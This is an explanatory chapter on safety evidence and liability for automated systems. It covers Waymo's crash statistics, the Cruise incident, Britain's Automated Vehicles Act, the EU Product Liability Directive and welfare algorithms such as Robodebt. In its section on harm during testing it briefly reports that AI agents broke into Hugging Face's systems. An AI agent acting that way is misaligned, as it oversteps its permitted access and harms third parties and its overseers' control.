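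Waymo's cars are newer than many of the cars in the human benchmark, but this explains very little of their better safety record. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Other gaps in the evidence are harder to close. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. Its figures also combine every version of the software. As with licensed medical AI, a good record under last year's version is only indirect evidence about a new update.

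The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, text at the wheel or race each other. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive, but they distinguish this from comparing them with how well a person could drive. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

### Whether the miles are enough to say anything about deaths

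Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly reach RAND's figure of 275 million, which assumes no deaths. At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo over those miles. In January 2025 a speeding car crashed into stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas, which Waymo's published figures don't cover.

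The national death rate is an imperfect comparison because it counts each death once, whereas a company's record includes every fatal crash that any of its cars was in, and because city streets differ from country roads. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison with human drivers on the same cities' streets, who were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

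A group of human drivers who average six fatal crashes would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. So even if Waymo had only two fatal crashes, its record would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a confident claim about deaths. The company accepts this and publishes no separate comparison for deaths.

The cars probably kill fewer people. A car that prevented 95% of the crashes that kill or seriously injure people would be unlikely to kill as many as before. But it could if it had a rare fault, such as one at railway crossings, that caused only a few crashes, nearly all of them fatal.

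### Safety cases

A company with no driving record still needs to justify putting its first driverless car on the road. It usually does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Nuclear power and offshore oil companies used safety cases long before carmakers did.

The argument is structured like a tree, with a general claim at the top. Waymo's is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides this claim into smaller ones by hazard and supports each separately. One branch for Ruth's taxi might look like this.

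1. The claim: the taxi will avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at least as often as an attentive driver would.
2. The conditions: mapped city streets, by day or night, without snow.
3. The pass mark: the highest collision rate the company will accept in its tests, which it sets before running them.
4. The evidence: simulations, trials on a closed track, and miles on public roads with a person at the wheel.
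5. The backup: what the car does if a sensor fails or gets covered in mud.
6. The follow-up: which events on the road would show that the claim was wrong, and who would then withdraw the cars.

Waymo tests each new version of its software against criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations. As part of this testing, Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a harder test than the crash benchmark. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to react.

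Those results are encouraging, but the company ran the simulations itself and had to assume how everyone else would behave. A safety case also covers only the hazards somebody has thought of. An independent reviewer helps with both problems if the reviewer knows enough to disagree with the engineers.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for a car's self-driving software before the car is authorised. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The government can authorise such a car only if a company, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, agrees to be its authorised self-driving entity. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must keep the car up to standard for as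 long as the authorisation lasts. If the car drives badly, officials can order changes, fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's level of safety, so Waymo's comparisons would not be enough to show that its cars meet it.

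According to figures in Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Without any of those crashes, the death rate would fall to about 0.5 per 100 million miles, and it would take about 590 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car's death rate was no higher than that. This overstates the fall, since some crashes involved more than one of these factors and others would have happened anyway.

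The Act treats a car with someone in the driving seat differently from an empty one or a taxi. Suppose Ruth buys a car that can drive itself on motorways. While it is driving itself, she is the "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge her over the way it drives, even if it runs someone over. She must still be fit to drive, have insurance and make sure any children wear seat belts. If the car signals for her to take over, she has to do so within a set time, after which her immunity ends.

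This is much fairer than asking Ruth to watch the road for hours in case the software makes a mistake. People are bad at this, and it would make her the moral crumple zone for the manufacturer. The arrangement is weakest when she has to take over. After watching a film for an hour, she may need time to understand what is happening on the road, so the authorisation has to specify how the car will warn her and what it will do if she doesn't respond.

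When a car has nobody in charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward permits for small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses to spring 2026. The pilots let companies carry passengers earlier, but they don't give private owners like Ruth any immunity.

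### Insurers who pay first

Suppose a car hits a cyclist and breaks his leg while driving itself. In an ordinary crash, he would have to show that the driver was careless, but here there was no driver, and he would struggle to examine the software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures, without anyone having to prove carelessness or a defect.

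The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If it pays the cyclist £60,000 and finds that a faulty sensor caused the crash, it can claim against the manufacturer, for example under product liability. The insurer has engineers, lawyers and a reason to pursue the claim. The cyclist keeps his money even if the insurer loses. Carol, by contrast, would have to sue over a bad prescription herself and argue about a $200 cap.

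The insurer can pay the cyclist less if he was partly to blame. It owes Ruth nothing for her own injuries if the accident happened entirely because she carelessly switched on the self-driving system where she shouldn't have. Her policy can also exclude her injuries if she failed to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety.

The cyclist still has to show that the car caused the accident. That is easy if the car hit him, but harder if it stopped suddenly for no reason and he swerved into a lamp post. The best evidence would be the car's recordings, which the manufacturer may control.

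### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. When Cruise described the crash to officials, it left out the dragging.

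The first impact might have been hard for anyone to avoid, but most human drivers would have got out to look before moving the car. Pulling over after a crash normally makes everyone safer, so a safety case would probably list it as a precaution. To see the danger in it, somebody had to consider that a person might be under the car.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met officials that day and tried to play them a video of the crash, but they didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A law firm that Cruise hired later found that the staff had meant officials to learn of the dragging from the video.

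California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

Nearly all the evidence about driverless cars starts with the companies, so honest reporting matters a great deal. Waymo's comparisons and those of Teoh and colleagues both depend on crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had parts blacked out, and some were blacked out completely.

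If Waymo had hidden three serious crashes, counting them would reduce its 95% improvement to about 90%. A single hidden crash could change the conclusion about deaths, because with one fatal crash instead of two, the same calculation would give a chance of less than 2% and Waymo's record would look statistically significant. There is no sign that Waymo has hidden any crashes, and a death is difficult to keep from the newspapers. It is easier for a company to leave out what its car did after a crash, as Cruise did, and engineers elsewhere may need that information.

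The British Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information from officials or give them false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone is then killed or badly hurt. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes in order to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Company employees may well speak more freely to these inspectors than to the police.

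### Traffic offences without a driver

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026 California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, usually within 72 hours.

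The notice does not carry an automatic fine, but a $200 fine would have little effect on a company with thousands of cars. The company would be more concerned if the department restricted its permit because of a hundred notices about the same junction. The success of the Californian approach depends on whether the department is willing to restrict permits for such reasons.

Other states have made different choices. Arizona lets police cite the company. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, and a 2025 state law also requires companies to hold a state authorisation, which officials can suspend. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator, but a person or company must still be held responsible for the offence.

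In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents happened after the company had updated the software to prevent them. If each car is a separate driver, 19 drivers could have committed one offence each, but if the software is the driver, it committed all 19, and a human with that record would probably have lost their licence. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December to correct the software, which suggests that it is more useful to treat the software as the driver.

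## European liability law for software and AI

Treating the software as the driver makes it easier to spot a pattern of offences, but software has no money to compensate the people it hurts. European lawmakers have considered three changes since 2017. Two have not become law: making machines themselves liable for compensation, and making it easier to sue careless companies. The third, which has become law, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective software even if they were careful.

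Suppose Marta, who is 74 and lives alone in Leipzig, buys a home monitor in January 2027. A camera and a wristband send data to cloud software that should call an ambulance if she shows signs of a stroke. One morning she has a stroke, and the software classifies it as a nap. Her daughter finds her six hours later, too late for the clot-dissolving drugs that doctors normally give within four and a half hours. Marta loses the use of her right arm and most of her speech, and her losses total €600,000.

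### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution accepted that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

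Euronews (2018) reported that in April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter. By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). The signatories thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot with a status modelled on a human's might acquire human rights, and that a status modelled on a company's would make no sense without people to represent and direct the robot.

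The worry about human rights isn't very convincing, because a law could let a robot hold money and be sued without giving it any other rights. The comparison with companies is a better objection. A government could appoint directors for Marta's monitor, but the directors, rather than the monitor, would then explain to her what went wrong.

The monitor would also need money to pay damages. If the maker had sold 50,000 monitors and given each one €100 of its own, Marta could win her case but collect only €100. Pooling the money would create a €5 million fund, enough for eight claims like hers. Insurance would work better. If two customers a year had valid claims of €600,000 each, it would cost €24 per monitor a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

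But the maker could buy the same insurance without the monitor becoming a legal person. Personhood could even leave Marta worse off if the monitor were liable to her instead of the maker. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, concluding that AI systems did not need legal personality.

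### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue companies or other users of AI for carelessness. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law.) Suppose a care company installed Marta's monitor and ignored a warning to move the camera. She would still have had to show that the company was careless. A court could then have presumed that this carelessness led the software to miss her stroke. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

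The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Reed Smith, a law firm, quotes the Commission's official reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and its promise to consider whether to try another approach. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris where US vice-president JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025).

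Reed Smith thought ordinary liability law and the new product liability rules should be enough. That is mostly right for Marta, who has a physical injury, but less convincing for someone whom hiring software rejects because of her race. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the proposed directive would have simplified.

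The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets safety rules and lets regulators fine companies that break them, and those fines wouldn't pay for Marta's care.

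### Software as a product

Van Sparrentak's comparison already holds for many injuries under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of carelessness. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old directive.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, lists apps, firmware and AI systems among the software that Germany's bill covers. The directive also treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is a health-monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors, much like Marta's.

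If the maker is outside the EU, Marta can claim against the importer or the maker's European representative. If there is neither, she may be able to claim against the company that stored and shipped the monitor.

She can claim for physical injury and for medically recognised psychological harm. Depression diagnosed by a psychiatrist after the stroke counts, but ordinary worry about having another stroke probably doesn't. The directive also covers damage to private property, without the old €500 threshold, and the loss of private data.

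A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it reaches the market. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This helps Marta, who bought the monitor so that someone would come if she had a stroke.

Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product left the factory. This made little sense for software that its maker could still change after release. A maker that still controls the software is now liable for dangerous updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the previous one defective.

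### Evidence, presumptions and defences

Marta still has to prove that she was harmed, that the monitor was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Most of the evidence is on the maker's computers. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence might be several million lines of sensor readings. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the court can also require the maker to present it in an understandable form.

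The directive also tells courts to presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

- The monitor was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the monitor broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the harm if the monitor was defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, and Marta shows that what she can't prove is at least likely.

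The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, if the defect arose outside its control, or if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. Compensation may be lower if the injured person was careless, for example if Marta had hung a towel over the camera. But the maker can't limit its liability in its terms of service, so a $200 cap like Doctronic's would not apply to a claim under the directive.

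The most important defence for AI is the development-risk defence, which protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Citing Matthias's argument about foresight shouldn't be enough here, because tests on recordings of other people's strokes could have shown how often the software mistakes a stroke for a nap. The defence is more plausible if the failure depends on a combination of circumstances that no known test would have found.

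### Marta's claim under the old and new rules

Suppose the maker had updated the software two weeks before Marta's stroke.

| Question | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cloud software a product? | Disputed | Yes |
| Is the maker liable for a defect introduced by the update? | Doubtful, if the monitor was safe when sold | Yes |
| Can Marta see the maker's test results? | Depends on national procedure, often very limited | A court can order disclosure |
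| Who proves the defect and causation? | Marta | Marta, with the help of presumptions |
| Does diagnosed depression count? | Depends on national law | Yes |

Under the old rules, she could also have sued for negligence. German courts already required manufacturers to prove they had not been careless once a customer had proved a defect, so her main difficulty would have been proving the defect.

The new rules make this easier, but Marta's case could still fail. Suppose the maker advertises that the monitor detects 90% of strokes. Tests show that the previous version detected 900 out of 1,000, and the updated version only 800. A court would probably find the update defective. But suppose the 200 strokes it misses include all 100 that the previous version missed. On those figures alone, there is an even chance that the previous version would have missed Marta's stroke too.

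Running the previous version on the recording from that morning could settle the question, if the maker has kept both. If the old version would have called an ambulance, Marta has strong evidence that the update caused the delay. If it would have missed her stroke too, she has to argue that a monitor can be defective even when it works as advertised. The directive requires courts to consider a safety product's failure, but it doesn't make every failure a defect. If it did, a company could hardly afford to sell a monitor that caught nine strokes in ten, even though most of its customers would be much safer with one.

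The maker could also argue that Marta would have been disabled anyway. If prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of a good recovery and the delay reduced it to 10%, she would probably have been disabled even if the ambulance had come at once. Severe disability is typical of a missed stroke, so a court may presume that the defect caused it. She could then get full compensation, or nothing if the maker's neurologist rebuts the presumption. French courts can award damages for a lost chance, but German courts generally don't.

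### Which countries have changed their law

EU countries must apply the directive in national law from 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. If Marta's monitor had reached the market by then, the old rules would normally apply.

Many governments are late. Reed Smith's survey from late summer 2026 gives this picture.

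| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Bill drafted | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the government published it on 27 October. Austria finished consulting on a draft in November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four of the 27 countries have now adopted laws, and others may have done so since the survey.

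A directive binds governments, and a private person generally can't use it directly against a company. If Marta lived in a country that had missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they could. If that wasn't enough, she might be able to sue the government for failing to act, but that would be hard for someone recovering from a stroke.

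National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Finland's draft has no development-risk defence, whereas Germany and most of the other countries it compares are keeping it. Countries can also decide whether to compensate pain and suffering. Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is excessively difficult, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

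### Harm that the directive doesn't cover

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim by themselves either. Businesses can't use the directive to claim for their own losses, and people can't claim for damage to property they use only for work.

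The directive also doesn't cover ordinary services. If the monitor had raised the alarm and a call-centre worker had ignored it, the software would have worked properly. Marta would have to sue the call centre for negligence or breach of contract, which the directive leaves to national law. The same applies to a doctor who misuses a working diagnostic program.

Information is harder to classify. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information, but it includes AI systems, so it isn't clear how a court would treat a chatbot that gave the same advice. The better view is that the chatbot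 is defective if its design makes it likely to give dangerous answers, because the customer is using a program that generates advice, and the maker can test and correct that program.

The directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing, because a maker can defend itself by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about responsibility before commercial release. Stanciuc gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even without that defence, Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company.

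### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent some of these harms. Makers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act names automation bias and requires makers to help overseers stay aware of it. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

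This list is sensible, but being aware of automation bias doesn't cure it, as the trial of AI-trained Pakistani doctors suggests. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Such a requirement would be dangerous in Marta's case, because an ambulance might have to wait while somebody watched the video.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay could also affect compensation. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective, but Marta can't rely on a rule that doesn't yet apply. The Act's requirement that high-risk systems log their operation is also delayed, and those logs could be her best evidence.

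### Whether insurers will cover AI

Liability is worth little to Marta if the maker has no money. The directive doesn't require makers to buy insurance, although EU medical device rules require them to have enough financial cover for their size and the risk. An insurer also wouldn't have to pay her first and recover the money later, as British motor insurers must after a crash caused by a self-driving car.

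Insurers disagree about whether to cover AI risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes any use of AI from some kinds of professional and management liability insurance. By contrast, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Doctronic says it has malpractice cover for its AI.

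In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new law could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies and urges brokers to act. A policy that covers only physical injury, for example, might not pay for Marta's depression.

Software is riskier to insure than ordinary accidents because one bad update can cause many claims at once. Ordinary accidents are spread over time, so insurers can cover them for a modest premium. At €24 per monitor, the maker's insurer would collect €1.2 million a year, enough for two claims like Marta's. If one bad update led to 50 such claims before anyone noticed, the insurer would owe €30 million. It could limit this risk by capping what it pays in a year, but then later claimants might get nothing from the policy. It could also require the maker to test each update on a few hundred monitors before sending it to all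 50,000.

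## Welfare payments decided by software

The new European rules would help Marta because faulty software injured her, but they don't cover purely financial losses. Wrong welfare decisions usually cause losses of this kind, which can still leave a family unable to buy food or pay rent. Governments have used software to decide who must pay benefits back, whom to investigate and who gets emergency cash. The most harmful of the three programmes below used no machine learning.

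| Programme | What the software did | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Calculated past overpayments and raised debts | No, it applied a fixed rule |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, piloted in 2023 | Picked out new applications to investigate | Yes |
| Novissi, Togo, from 2020 | Chose who would get emergency cash | Yes, when it expanded to poor rural areas |

### Robodebt and income averaging

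Suppose Jess works in an Australian warehouse from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, and truthfully reports no earnings for them.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office may know only the total an employer paid them that year. Suppose Jess's employer paid her A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and she had no job for the other 13. Robodebt's software would compare the tax office's total with the income she had reported to the welfare agency and ask her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, it would divide A$26,000 by 26 and treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

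Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would get A$50, so the software calculates that the government overpaid Jess by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$5,850, possibly with a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes. Professor Whiteford found, in an analysis described by ANU Reporter, that almost nobody who had earnings while on benefits had such a steady income. The software often averaged over whatever period the employer had reported, so exact dates from the warehouse might have prevented the error in Jess's case. But employers only had to give the tax year.

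Replying could also leave Jess with a debt. The department asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings. If Jess confirmed that she had earned A$26,000, which was true, the software could average that figure and raise the debt anyway. Nobody warned her of this, according to the extract from the official inquiry's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but used the differences only to pick about 20,000 files a year for review. An officer looked at each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got pay details from the employer. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and by late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt.

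Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, though the department had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

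### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

Around Christmas 2016, newspapers ran many stories about people facing debts they didn't owe, and about a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme. Officials gave him a misleading account of the earlier legal advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report in response to critics.

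Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version.

Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, then concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry set up by the next government, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

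The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the sum as covering legal costs and interest for some of those affected.

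The claimants' lawyers later appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

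### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In the Netherlands, national officials used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation.

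Caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and not very well. They flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong. At those rates, more than 35 of every 1,000 applicants would be investigated without anything wrong being found. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and payments may be late during an investigation.

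Smart Check was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how it calculated each score.

A flag didn't stop anyone's money. According to *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city also trained its staff to resist automation bias. The software therefore had much less power over applicants than Robodebt had over Jess.

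The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model, converted below to figures for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with nothing to investigate | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
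| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the last measure, and against non-Dutch applicants by the two before it. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But if the city had cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, to match the Dutch, a non-Dutch applicant whose application had no problems would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally by all these measures at once.

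Past caseworkers' prejudices may also have affected which applications the model learned to treat as suspicious. The city tried to correct for this by giving less weight in training to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had needed investigating, and more to those in which they hadn't. It did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the groups.

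The city then used the model on real applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

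The extra investigations probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, a far higher share than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold, but it had no similarly easy way to fix the bias. It dropped the project that November.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had told the city to stop, although the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection advisers had approved the plan. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply to an accurate model too, so the pilot doesn't prove the council right. Amsterdam could tell that the software was no real improvement because it had measured its caseworkers' errors before replacing them.

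### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

When the pandemic cut off many people's earnings in 2020, Togo's government had no register showing who was poor. Its Novissi programme sent cash to people's mobile phones, at first mainly to informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. It identified them by the occupation they had given when registering to vote.

To reach the countryside, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers. They used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small local districts). Interviewers questioned several thousand phone users there about their circumstances. A model learned which patterns of calls, texts and mobile payments were associated with poverty, and used them to estimate how poor other subscribers were. People whose estimated spending was below US$1.25 a day could receive money.

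*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) found that the phone method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographical methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest places. If a geographical method missed 600 of every 1,000 poor people, the phone method would miss between 474 and 576. The phone method wrongly excluded 9–35% more poor people than methods that need a complete social register, which Togo did not have.

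Even the better method missed about half of the poorest people it was meant to reach. The rural comparison also relied on a phone survey, so it left out people without phones, who were probably among the poorest. Still, choosing recipients imperfectly within weeks can be much better than waiting for a careful census that is finished after the emergency. People whom Novissi missed lost a chance of help, which is serious, but they did not receive demands for thousands of dollars.

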